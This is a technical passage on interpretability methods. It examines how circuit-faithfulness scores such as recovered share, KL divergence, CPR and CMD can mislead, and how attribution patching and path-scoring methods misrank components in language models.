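- **Loss** depends only on the probability of the correct token. A circuit that is 0.5 nats better than the model on one prompt and 0.5 nats worse on another recovers 100% of the loss.
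- **The logit difference** depends on only two tokens. If a circuit lowers both of their logits by 10, a third token may become the model's first choice, but the score stays at 100%.
- **KL divergence** detects both of these errors, but does not show whether the circuit is better or worse at the task than the model. It also has no natural 100%, so a value such as 0.2 is hard to interpret alone.

KL divergence can also fail for numerical reasons. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that rounding turned some very small probabilities into zeros in Pythia-160M, which made the divergence infinite.

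All three compare only outputs, so none can detect omitted paths that cancel each other on every prompt. A circuit that omits paths contributing +4 and −4 has the same output as one that includes both.

### Errors that cancel across prompts

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3 on two prompts, and a circuit gives 6 on one and 0 on the other. The table shows the result if the model chooses between only two tokens.

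| | First prompt | Second prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model's logit difference | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Circuit's logit difference | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Recovered share | 200% | 0% | 100% |
| Full model's loss | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| Circuit's loss | 0.002 | 0.693 | 0.348 |
| KL divergence | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The average recovered share is 100%, although the circuit does not match the full model on either prompt and cannot do the task on the second. The loss is more informative here, because it rises much more when the logit difference drops from 3 to 0 than it falls when the difference grows from 3 to 6. Measured against a baseline that gives the two tokens equal probability, the circuit recovers 54% of the loss.

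Something like this happens in the name task. Miller and colleagues retested the circuit of Wang and colleagues and found that its average recovery was good, but that recovery varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the prompts covered a range of up to 50%, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit should have low variance across prompts, since otherwise very high and very low scores may cancel out in the average.

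The score also depends on the order of averaging. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the ratio. Miller and colleagues found that taking the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher scores. In an invented example with two prompts, the model's logit difference is 6 and the circuit's is 5 on the first, so the share is 83%. On the second, the model's is 0.1 and the circuit's is 1, so the share is 1,000%. The average of the shares is 542%, while the ratio of the averages is 98%.

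Wu and colleagues traced the most extreme scores to such small denominators. They call the distance of the recovered share from 1 unfaithfulness, and found that it was usually largest where the model's own behaviour was weakest. Without the division, the gap between circuit and model instead tended to grow with the size of the behaviour. They saw these trends in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on three tasks, even when they searched for a separate circuit for every prompt. Their explanation is that a stronger response comes mainly from the most important edges, while the importance in a weak response is spread over more edges, so a circuit of fixed size captures less of it.

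They conclude that the variation between prompts is largely benign and recommend averaging before taking the ratio, which gives less weight to prompts where the model barely responds. This deals with the 1,000% outlier, but it also gives the circuit in the table a perfect score, because the signed errors of +3 and −3 cancel before the division. Their argument explains why some ratios are huge, but it does not justify averaging signed errors on prompts where the model responds strongly.

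A simple alternative is to divide the sum of the absolute errors by the sum of the absolute values of the model's logit differences. The circuit in the table then has an error of 6 / 6 = 100%, and the pair with the small denominator has an error of 1.9 / 6.1 = 31%. This measure prevents a small denominator from dominating and errors of opposite sign from cancelling.

### Scores above 100%, and scores that fall

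A circuit can recover more than 100% of the behaviour when it omits paths that oppose the answer. In the four-path example, the +6 path alone recovers more than 100%, and adding the −5 path lowers the share. Because a path's contribution can be positive or negative, adding a path can raise or lower the share, and a partial sum can fall below zero or exceed the full total.

Real circuits can also recover more than 100% of the behaviour. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit in Pythia-70M that recovered 348% on one kind of temporarily ambiguous sentence. This happened even though the circuit included units with strong negative effects as well as positive ones, since it contained every unit whose estimated effect was above a threshold in absolute size. In a larger model, Gemma, the circuits recovered only 7% and 23%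 on two sentence types. As the researchers lowered the threshold to include more units, the share recovered moved slowly and unevenly towards 100%.

Wu and colleagues give a more extreme case for a single prompt. With only 31 edges, the unfaithfulness was 0.267. With more edges, it rose to around 80, meaning that the circuit's response differed from the model's by 80 times the size of the model's response. An experimenter who tested only the 31-edge circuit would apparently have a small and fairly accurate explanation, but adding more of the real network makes it far less accurate. To discount such lucky sizes, Wu and colleagues report for each size the worst unfaithfulness at that size or any larger one.

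Interactions between components also affect the score. In the name task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 3.68, and patching only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered it by 1.44. By the benchmark's formula, with only attention heads ablated, the 26-head circuit recovers (3.68 − 1.44) / 3.68 = 61%. But patching only the 26 heads in the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, which is 129% of the drop from patching all 144. If the heads acted independently, the two percentages would be equal.

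Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, therefore score removal and recovery separately. They gave Pythia-410M long strings of symbols and measured how its preference between two answer words changed when they changed the symbol counts. If Δ is this change in the intact model, Δ′ the change after they set the chosen heads to zero, and Γ the change they could produce by patching the same heads with their average outputs from the other count, then

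removal = 1 − |Δ′| / |Δ|

recovery = 1 − |Δ − Γ| / |Δ|

The recovery score penalises overshooting, so a Γ of twice Δ scores 0, the same as no effect. Scoring each prompt this way would give the 200% and 0% in the earlier example an average of 0 instead of 100%. But Li and colleagues patch heads inside an otherwise intact model, so their recovery score does not measure whether those heads could produce the behaviour without the others.

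### CPR and CMD

Since the recovered share can change so much with circuit size, Mueller and colleagues score a method on a whole series of circuits. They use two scores, and both start from a curve of the recovered share, f, against the proportion of the network's edges in the circuit, k:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line at 100%, and 0 is best. The competition that Arad and colleagues reported on used both scores.

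The four-path example shows how the scores can conflict. The table adds paths in order of either absolute value or signed value (from most positive to most negative), and takes an unweighted average over the four subset sizes instead of an integral.

| Number of paths | Kept by absolute size | Recovered share | Kept by sign | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6 | 200% | +6 | 200% |
| 2 | +6, −5 | 33% | +6, +4 | 333% |
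| 3 | +6, −5, +4 | 167% | +6, +4, −2 | 267% |
| 4 | all | 100% | all | 100% |
| **CPR** (higher is better) | | 1.25 | | 2.25 |
| **CMD** (lower is better) | | 0.58 | | 1.25 |

Ranking edges by signed score gives the better CPR, and ranking them by absolute score gives the better CMD. A high CPR indicates that the chosen edges support the answer, while a low CMD indicates that they reproduce the model's actual preference. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) reports that the benchmark's code also ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD.

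CPR has no upper limit and is often far above 1. Nikankin and colleagues report that the standard method scored 2.49 on the name task in GPT-2 small, 2.27 in Qwen-2.5 and 5.62 in Gemma-2. The last score means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits favoured the right name more than five times as strongly as the full model did. CPR measures how well a method removes opposition to the right answer, so a high score is little evidence that a circuit closely resembles the model.

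Edin and colleagues object to CMD for a different reason. A method that correctly identifies a strong negative component will include it early, which lowers the recovered share and worsens the score. The four-path example doesn't show this, but paths of −6, +5 and +4 do. Adding them by absolute size would give shares of −200%, −33% and 100%, and a CMD of 1.44. Adding them by sign would give 167%, 300% and 100%, and a CMD of 0.89. The signed ranking would have the better CMD too, although it leaves the largest path until last. CMD measures whether each circuit's output is close to the model's when everything else is ablated. Edin and colleagues are right that it does not measure whether a method has found the most important parts.

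CMD does not solve the problem of averaging either. If the experimenter averages the logit difference over prompts before calculating f, the errors cancel before CMD takes the absolute value, and the circuit that recovers 200% on one prompt and 0% on another has a distance of zero.

Another weakness is the spacing of the circuit sizes. Mueller and colleagues test circuits with 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges, and join the points with straight lines to estimate the area. In the formula above, this gives the circuit with half the edges about 40% of the total weight, and the four circuits with 1% or fewer about 1.4% between them. A method could recover nothing at any of those four sizes and still have a CMD as low as 0.014.

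A person might hope to understand only the small circuits, so a low CMD is weak evidence that a short explanation works. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the best methods have a CMD of 0.02 or 0.03, which mainly shows that circuits with a fifth or a half of the edges behave like the model. Arora and colleagues still used CMD to compare methods in January 2026. It would be more useful alongside the recovered share at one or two small sizes.

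### What replaces the omitted parts

Experimenters have to replace everything outside the circuit with something, and their choice changes the score. Suppose the circuit is the +6 path from the four-path example, and the other three paths contribute −3 in total on every prompt. Replacing those three with zero gives a logit difference of 6, or 200% of the full model's. Replacing them with their averages gives 6 − 3 = 3, or 100%, because the averages still contribute the −3 that the circuit leaves out.

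Zero ablation is the most disruptive of the common choices. A component normally adds something to the residual stream on every prompt, and later components were trained with that contribution present, so removing it can disrupt them even if the component is irrelevant to the task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a circuit needed more components to keep good performance under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

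Miller and colleagues tested how much such choices matter for the name-task circuit. Wang and colleagues had reported a recovery of 87% after replacing whole components with averages, except at the token positions that the circuit specifies. Miller and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time:

- Ablating edges instead of whole components gave substantially higher scores. With the specified positions, the median was well over 100%, although this version best matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed.
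- Replacing components with values from a single other prompt (resampling) gave lower scores than averages.
- Ablating every position outside the circuit's components, instead of respecting the specified positions, lowered the scores.
- Calculating the averages from a larger set of prompts raised the scores.

They argue that Wang and colleagues might have found a different circuit with another method, because the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Mean ablation preserves whatever is the same on every prompt, such as the fact that the next word should be a name, so the circuit only needs to choose which name. With zero ablation, the circuit also has to supply the information that a name comes next.

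Miller and colleagues studied a small compiled transformer with known weights that calculates what proportion of the tokens so far are the letter x. One of its edges carries only information about position, which is the same for every prompt of a given length. Replacing this edge's value with one from another prompt of that length changes nothing, so a search that uses resampling leaves the edge out. Replacing it with zero breaks the calculation, so the circuit under zero ablation includes the edge. Earlier work had compared the results of resampling searches with the zero-ablation circuit and counted the missing edge as an error. When Miller and colleagues compared results with the circuit that matched the ablation used, all three methods they tested recovered it perfectly.

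Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two effects of replacing a component's value. Deletion removes the information the component supplied. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so later components treat the prompt as a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurs in training. They argue that only deletion shows what the component was for. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's value with the constant, found by gradient descent, that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones.

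They compared the methods on single heads and MLPs in the name task, measuring damage as the KL divergence from the full model. The table shows how much less damage optimal ablation caused for the median component.

| Replacement | What it puts in | Damage under optimal ablation, as a share of this method's |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | 11.1% |
| Resampled | The value from a random other prompt in the task | 17.7% |
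| Mean | The average value over the task | 33.0% |
| Counterfactual | The value from a matched prompt with other names | 88.9% |

If their interpretation is right, most of the damage under zero ablation comes from the replacement value rather than the loss of the component. The gap between ablation methods is also large for whole circuits. With 1,000 edges, the best circuits had a KL divergence under optimal ablation that was 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling.

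The low numbers partly follow from the definition, because no other constant, and no random value chosen without regard to the prompt, can do less damage than the constant chosen to minimise it. Fitting the constants could also hide a problem with the circuit. In the four-path example, the best constants would supply the missing −3, and the experimenter would not learn that the +6 path needs opposition to give the right answer. Li and Janson provide some outside support for optimal ablation by testing circuits that people had worked out by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best automatic circuit of the same size had a divergence 29% lower than the hand-made circuit on the name task. Under the other methods, smaller automatic circuits had divergences 84% to 85% lower. They take this as evidence that optimal ablation is fairer to circuits that contain the right parts.

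The benchmark results do not show which replacement method is best. Mueller and colleagues ran the same gradient-based circuit search with three kinds of replacement. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the CMD was 0.03 for counterfactual values, 0.29 for averages and 0.30 for optimal constants. But they scored all the circuits by ablating with counterfactual values, which, as they acknowledge, favoured the search that used those values.

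### Different samples and different wordings

The recovered share also depends on the prompts used to measure it. In the name task, Miller and colleagues found higher scores when the repeated name came first in the opening phrase than when it came second, although the correct answer is the same in both versions.

Wu and colleagues studied this more systematically. They drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same set of about 10,000, searched for a circuit on each, and measured the overlap between circuits as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges that appear in either circuit. The standard search method gave noticeably different circuits for different samples. Their method, which weights each gradient by how far the activation moves at that point, gave equal or higher overlaps, but its circuits did not consistently recover more of the behaviour. Different sets of edges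 can therefore recover a good share of the behaviour.

Changing the wording has a larger effect. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups had almost no edges in common. One test applied the circuit for the prompt "The senators like to watch television shows and" to the prompt "The teachers the parent". The first prompt needs a plural verb, and the second needs a singular one to agree with "parent". On the second prompt, the full model assigned the correct form 0.120 more probability than the wrong form, and the prompt's own circuit assigned it 0.072 more. The first prompt's circuit assigned the wrong form 0.224 more. The prompts also have different correct answers, so wording alone may not explain the failure.

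The same holds for weight-sparse models like those of Gao and colleagues. Wu and colleagues tested one on choosing between closing quotation marks, using circuits with about 5% of the edges. Each circuit matched the model almost exactly on its own prompt, with an average unfaithfulness of 0.0025, but circuits for different templates overlapped by only 31% on average, compared with 37% for an ordinary model of similar ability.

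Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find one circuit for a whole task, since there are endless ways to phrase it. Their evidence doesn't require such a strong conclusion. Two circuits with few common edges could still carry out similar steps, and they tested only a few tasks in fairly small models. But an experimenter who reports how much of the behaviour a circuit recovers on one template has little reason to expect the same circuit to work on another.

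### Completeness

A circuit can have a recovered share of 100% and still omit a path that the model uses. Suppose either of two paths can raise the logit difference to 3 on its own, and having both adds nothing. A circuit with only one of them recovers 100%. Someone who relied on that circuit might expect the model to fail without that path, but the other path would keep the logit difference at 3.

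Wang and colleagues introduced completeness to detect such gaps. For any subset K of the circuit's components, the experimenter removes K from both the circuit and the full model and compares the results:

incompleteness(K) = |m(C without K) − m(M without K)|

If a circuit is complete, the gap between it and the model stays small whichever set of parts K is removed from both. In the example, removing the kept route takes the circuit to 0 and leaves the model at 3, so the gap is 3. The simpler name-task circuit, which leaves out the negative heads, did worse on this test than the full circuit.

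A circuit with 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, and Wu and colleagues call the measure computationally intractable. Researchers can test only some of the subsets, such as each group of heads with the same role, so they may miss the worst one.

Completeness can also fail to detect an opposing route. If a circuit keeps a path contributing +3 and omits paths contributing +4 and −4, and these contributions are fixed, removing the +3 path takes both the circuit and the model to 0. The test shows no gap, although the circuit omits the two largest paths. If the −4 path instead responds to the +3 path, as head 10.7 responds to the name movers, removing the +3 path also weakens the −4 path, and a gap appears.

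Ablating random subsets of the omitted parts, as the comment on Drori's post recommends, can reveal fixed paths that cancel, but averaging the scores would still hide them. If two omitted paths contribute +4 and −4, the four combinations give logit differences of 3, 7, −1 and 3. These average 3, so only the spread or the worst case shows that the two paths matter.

### Comparison with random circuits

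A recovered share is easier to interpret when compared with the score of a random circuit. Mueller and colleagues gave every edge a random score between −1 and 1, built circuits from the scores the same way they did for the real methods, and averaged the results over three random seeds. These circuits had a CMD between 0.68 and 0.75, depending on the model and task.

At the circuit sizes the benchmark uses, a method that recovered nothing until it included every edge would have a CMD of about 0.75. So the random circuits probably recovered very little, even with half the network's edges. The best methods did far better, with scores of 0.02 to 0.03. But one method, which chooses edges by the similarity between what one component writes and what the next one reads, did worse than random circuits on the name task in Llama 3.1, scoring 0.83 compared with 0.74.

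Random circuits are a weak control if most of the network has little to do with the task, as with Oskin's random sets of eight components. Li and colleagues used a stricter control, comparing their chosen heads with random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer. Across four orderings of the symbols, removing the chosen heads eliminated 66% to 92% of the effect, compared with 2% to 7% for the random sets. They then tested eight heads, chosen only on symbol strings, on questions about written reports. Ablating these heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for the matched random sets. The second result is better evidence because the heads were tested on a task that wasn't used to choose them.

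Neither control detects when a search has fitted the circuit to the score. Drori's pruning found a circuit for a nonsense task the model had never learned, and a random circuit of the same size would almost certainly have failed that task. A better control for this problem is to run the same search on a behaviour the model does not have. If the search still finds a small circuit with a high score, the score is weak evidence about the model.

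### What to report with a recovered share

- The formula, the baseline that counts as 0%, and whether the averaging came before or after the division.
- The spread across prompts and the average absolute error, as well as the average share.
- The replacement values and the prompts they came from, with the score under at least one other kind of replacement.
- The number and type of parts kept, the token positions ablated, and the scores for several nearby sizes.
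- The score on new prompts, including different wordings.
- The effect of removing the circuit itself, and the worst result from ablating random subsets of what it omits.
- The scores of random circuits matched by size and layer, and of the same search on a behaviour that the model lacks.

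## When ranking paths by size picks the wrong ones

Researchers can compute a recovered share only for a circuit they have already chosen. To choose one, they usually score every path, edge or component and keep those with the largest scores. Inaccurate scores can make this method pick the wrong parts, but it can also do so when every score is exact.

In the four-path example, the paths contribute +6, −5, +4 and −2, for a net of 3, and there is no measurement error. The table compares the largest paths with the selection whose total is closest to 3.

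| Number of paths | Largest by size | Total | Closest to the net | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6 | 6 | +4 | 4 |
| 2 | +6, −5 | 1 | +6, −2 | 4 |
| 3 | +6, −5, +4 | 5 | +6, −5, +4 | 5 |

The two largest paths miss the net by 2, while +6 and −2 miss it by only 1, as do +4 and −2. Both of these closer pairs contain −2, the smallest path, but the closest set of three leaves it out. A ranking can only add paths as the circuit grows, so no ranking of these paths, whatever the score, gives the closest circuit at every size.

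The closest circuit isn't necessarily the best explanation, though. The pair +6 and −2 comes close to the total because the omitted paths, −5 and +4, nearly cancel. Someone who wants to know which paths have large effects would want −5 included, and ranking by size includes it if the scores are right. Most proposed repairs therefore try to make the scores more accurate.

### Attribution patching

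Exact scores take too long to compute in a large model, because patching needs a separate run for each component. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neurons to test, counting each neuron once per position. Neel Nanda proposed a shortcut called attribution patching, which estimates the effect of patching a component as

estimate = (altered value − original value) · gradient

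The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when the component's value moves slightly from its original value. Running the model once on each prompt, plus one backward pass to compute all the gradients, gives an estimate for every component. Edge attribution patching does the same for the connections between components, using the gradient at the receiving end.

In the earlier example, the output is the square of the stream. Its rate of change with respect to the stream is 8 on the original prompt, so if the component's 1 falls to 0 on the altered prompt while the bypass still adds 3, the estimated effect is −1 × 8 = −8. Patching the component lowers the output from 16 to 9, so the true effect is −7.

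In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) sorted the components by the absolute value of these estimates and then patched them one by one, starting with the largest. An overestimate leads to one unnecessary run, because patching reveals the true effect. An underestimate is more serious, because they may never test that component. They found that cancellation and saturation are two common causes of large underestimates.

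### Cancellation inside one gradient

A component can affect the output directly, through what it writes to the residual stream, and indirectly, through later components that read what it wrote. The gradient adds the two effects. If they nearly cancel, a small error in one can remove most of the total.

For example, suppose a component has a direct effect of +10 and an indirect effect of −9, so that patching it changes the output by 1. If attribution patching overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated indirect effect is −9.9 and the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

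Kramár and colleagues tested this on single neurons in Pythia-12B, using a pair of prompts that ask for the country of Barcelona or Beijing. For each neuron, they divided the size of the direct effect by the size of the total effect. A ratio well above 1 means that the indirect effect offsets much of the direct one. The three most important neurons that attribution patching missed and their repair recovered had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. If the direct and total effects have the same sign, the indirect effect offset 81% of the direct effect in the first neuron and 92% in the second. The third neuron has no direct effect, so this kind of cancellation cannot explain why attribution patching missed it, although opposing indirect routes could.

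Their repair, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, and each time it sets the gradient through that layer to zero. It then adds up the absolute values of the resulting estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the example component is in the first layer of a four-layer model and its whole indirect effect runs through the third:

| Layer dropped | Estimate |
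|---|---|
| First (the component's own) | 0 |
| Second | 0.1 |
| Third | 10 |
| Fourth | 0.1 |

The GradDrop score is 10.2 / 3 = 3.4. This is further from the true effect of 1 than 0.1 is in absolute terms, but it is large enough for researchers to test the component, and patching will then give the correct effect. GradDrop is therefore useful for finding components but not for measuring their effects. Its scores also move towards the gross effect, so a component with large opposing paths can score highly even if its net effect is small.

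GradDrop can't separate two opposing paths that run through different heads in the same layer, because each backward pass either keeps both or drops both. It also helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompt pairs, since the cancellation usually depends on the particular pair. On attention components, most of the improvement came from a separate correction for saturation.

They also estimate how large a missed effect could be. They patch random subsets of the components outside the top of the list, then compare the average effect of the subsets that contain a given component with the average of those that don't. This gives an upper limit on the missed effect at a chosen confidence level, but it relies on component effects roughly adding up. The interactions in the name task show that they sometimes don't.

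### Flat regions

A gradient measures only how the output responds to small changes from the original value, so it can be close to zero even when moving all the way to the altered value would have a large effect.

Attention weights often have this problem. If only one key changes, the attention weight on its position follows an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0 and 1. Suppose the score that determines the weight is 6 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.5, a change of about −0.498. The gradient at 6 is only 0.0025, and multiplying it by the score change of −6 gives an estimate of −0.015, about 34 times too small.

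Kramár and colleagues deal with this by recalculating the attention weights exactly with the altered query or key, then multiplying the change in the weights by the gradient with respect to the weights. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two ordinary runs of the model. The effect of everything after the attention weights is still estimated linearly.

The method in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* averages the gradient over five points on a straight line between the two prompts' token embeddings, as Integrated Gradients does. If the score in the example fell in equal steps, this average would give an estimate of −0.35, much closer to −0.498 than −0.015 is. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, plain attribution patching chose many heads with no incoming edges in the circuit. Such heads carry only altered values, so the researchers pruned them, which left no edges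 in the circuits that had started with 100 and 200. This did not happen when they averaged the gradients.

The averaged scores correlated better with the exact patching scores, but their total error was not consistently lower, and their ranking of all edges matched the exact ranking less well. They did better on roughly the 50 most important edges, which the researchers suggest is why the circuits built from them recovered more of the behaviour.

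Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, argue that the straight line can itself pass through flat regions. For an edge they examined in the name task, the gradient was close to zero in the first and last fifths of the line. They replace the line with a path that depends on the model, where each step moves in the direction that most quickly brings the output towards its value under the altered activation. The table shows how much of the behaviour circuits in GPT-2 small recovered after they removed 97.5% of the edges:

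| Method | Name task | Predicting a later year | Time, name task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at one point | 56.9% | 96.3% | 12.6 s |
| Average over a straight line | 62.4% | 97.6% | 49.7 s |
| Average over the adaptive path | 80.1% | 99.8% | 232.5 s |

The gain on the name task is large, but it is less clear that flat regions caused the original problem. The output doesn't change in a flat region, so sampling there isn't an error. It does waste sample points, which could matter with only five, so using more points on the straight line might also have helped. Zhang and colleagues also multiply the average gradient by the straight-line difference between the two activations, although their path is curved. Their scores therefore need not add up to the change in output, whereas those of Liu and colleagues do.

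### Curvature

The squaring example had no cancellation or flat region, but the estimate was still −8 instead of −7, because the gradient changes as the component moves. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct for this with the next term of the Taylor expansion:

corrected estimate = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the component's value, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. In the example, δ is −1 and H is 2, so the correction is +1 and the corrected estimate is exactly −7. One extra backward pass gives the correction for a component.

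Zhang and Wang also divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score. In the example, this score is 1/8, so the original estimate was fairly good. In tests on Pythia-410M, they flagged every component with a score above 0.3. These made up 40% of all components and included 89% of those where the estimate was wrong by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. These figures imply that about 16% of all components did, so a flagged component was a little over twice as likely as a random one to have a large error.

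Zhang and Wang found that most of the curvature came from the rest of the network, not from the component's own activation function. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They conclude that earlier corrections, including that of Kramár and colleagues, are incomplete because those corrections use only local information. The criticism is fair for the attention correction, which linearises everything after the attention weights, but GradDrop operates on later layers. Zhang and Wang did not include Kramár and colleagues' method in their comparison because it scores different units.

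They say that the correction reduced the error on attention heads by 72% to 90%. The results in their main table are mostly less favourable. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, for fourteen combinations of model and task. The single correction reduced this error by 4% to 62% on twelve combinations and by 92% on another. On the remaining one, the name task in Pythia-410M, the error rose from 22% to 47% because the change in activation was so large that the expansion was no longer accurate.

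To fix such cases, Zhang and Wang split the change into several smaller steps and recalculate the gradient and the correction at each. With K steps, the upper bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K². Five steps reduced the 47% to 18%. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the error was 18% with plain attribution patching, 12% with one correction and 3% with five steps. Some tasks improved much less. On factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error only from 53% to 49%.

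Head 4.11 in GPT-2 small ranked seventh in the name task by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Its reliability score was 1.32, so the test flagged it, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

### Cancellation across token positions

Each component or edge operates at every token position. Methods for finding circuits usually sum an edge's scores over all positions and then rank the totals. An edge that scores +8 at one position and −7 at another has a total of 1, so it ranks below an edge that scores +2, +1 and +1, which has a total of 4. The second edge ranks higher even though its effect at each position is much smaller.

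Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured this on the name task in GPT-2 small. They ranked the edges by the sum of their signed scores over positions, and again by the sum of their absolute scores. The top 1% of edges in the two rankings differed by 17.1%, or about 56 of 325 edges (the model has 32,491 in total). When they used the same ranking method on different samples of the data, the lists differed by only 3.9%.

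Adding absolute values can cause the opposite error, because an edge with small effects at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position. Haklay and colleagues tested for this by comparing the sum of the absolute scores with the largest absolute score at any position. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.5%, compared with 3.6% in the control.

They fix this by scoring each edge separately at each position. They also have to score the links between positions, which run through a head's queries, keys and values. For these links, they recompute the head's output exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after it. On the year task, the resulting circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary ones and recovered about as much of the behaviour. Much of the reduction comes from including an edge only at the positions where it matters.

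The method requires each position to play the same role in every prompt, which is rarely true of ordinary text. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. A language model can write and apply these labels, and the resulting circuits were about as good as those from human labels. However, the method still adds up signed scores within each span and averages them over prompts, so opposing effects inside a long span or on different prompts can cancel.

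Exact patching would not remove this problem. If an experimenter patched the first edge in the example at both positions together and the effects added up, the output would change by only 1. That is correct for the edge as a whole, but treating the positions as one unit hides two large effects. Kramár and colleagues avoid cancellation across positions and across prompt pairs by treating each position as a separate component and taking the absolute value for each prompt pair before averaging.

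### Too many negative edges

Ranking by absolute score is right for finding the parts with large effects, but the resulting circuit may include too many parts that oppose the behaviour being studied. Nikankin and colleagues found that this ranking often selected too many negative edges, and that circuits with too many of them misrepresented the model's behaviour.

One proposed method is to choose a fixed share of the circuit's k edges from those with the highest positive scores, then choose the rest by absolute score. With a share of 0.6 and 100 edges, at least 60 edges would support the answer.

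On validation data, Nikankin and colleagues found that this rule gave a better CMD than the standard selection on three of six combinations of model and task and a worse one on the other three. The best case was the name task in GPT-2 small, where the CMD fell from 0.041 to 0.022. The best quota also varied with the model and task, so they had to tune it each time. A tuned quota may compensate for a shortage of positive edges in one setting, but it doesn't show which negative edges belong in the circuit.

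The quota also can't select the best pair in the four-path example. Reserving one of the two places for a positive path still gives +6 and −5, and reserving both gives +6 and +4, which total 10.

The sign of an edge's score can also depend on the sample. Nikankin and colleagues drew ten random samples from the same data and found that 9.1% of the edges changed sign between samples on the name task in GPT-2 small, and 6.5% did on multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5. Keeping only the edges whose sign was consistent raised the CPR on all six combinations, but it more than doubled the CMD on the name task in GPT-2 small.

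They also replaced the usual step-by-step selection with an optimiser that finds the connected set of edges with the highest total score. This gave much higher totals, but the circuits did not recover the behaviour much better. Nikankin and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores are still inaccurate. They may be right, but the four-path example suggests another reason. When choosing two paths, maximising the total of the signed scores selects +6 and +4, and maximising the total of the absolute scores selects +6 and −5. Even with perfect scores, neither goal would select the circuit closest to the model.

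### Scoring whole paths

An edge's score can hide cancelling paths, just as a component's can. Two recent methods rank complete paths instead.

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, measure the effect of a single path by passing a change along it:

1. Remove the first component's output from the input of the next component on the path, and leave all its other inputs as they were in the normal run.
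2. Rerun only that next component, and record how much its output changes.
3. Pass this change, and nothing else, to the following component. Repeat until the change reaches the logits.

For a path through b and then c, the change in c's output is

Δc = f(x + Δb) − f(x)

where f is the function that c computes, x is its normal input and Δb is the change in b's output. The method recomputes each component exactly and uses no gradients, so saturation and curvature don't distort the score. Interactions remain, because the score describes removing one path while all the others are intact. As in the first section's toy network, such scores need not add up to the output.

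The search for paths has a more serious problem. It starts at the logits and works backward, extending a partial path only if removing that partial path has a large enough effect. Brunello and colleagues assume that a complete path contributes no more than the partial path that leads to it, but this assumption fails when paths cancel. In the four-path example, the partial path from the second head to the logits contributes −5 + 4 = −1. A search with a threshold of 1 would stop there and miss the +4 path, whose contribution is four times the threshold. The search of Liu and colleagues avoids this by using an upper limit on what any completion could contribute.

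On the name task in GPT-2 small, the method found 97.5% of the components in the circuit of Wang and colleagues, leaving out the negative name movers, but only 47.6% of the edges. To enter the benchmark, Brunello and colleagues had to convert their path scores into edge scores, so they gave each edge the sum of the scores of all the paths through it. With replacement values from other prompts, the resulting circuits had a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 small, matching the best methods in their comparison. On Qwen-2.5, the CMD was 0.57, not much better than the 0.72 of random circuits. They think the search found too few edges in the larger model. A lower threshold would find more, but the number of paths to evaluate grows exponentially.

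Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, look for chains of components that carry out a general skill, such as continuing a repeated sequence. To separate the paths through an MLP, they write its output as

MLP(x + y) = MLP(x) + MLP(y) + compensation

The compensation term is whatever is needed to make the equation exact. The first section's neuron is active only when both inputs arrive, so its whole output of 0.5 is in the compensation term, which belongs to neither path. Chen and colleagues describe the decomposition as lossless and linear, which is true of the sum. But the compensation term depends on both inputs, so removing one path would change it. Chen and colleagues also leave these terms out of the paths they report. The decomposition therefore puts the interaction in a separate term without showing how to divide it between the paths.

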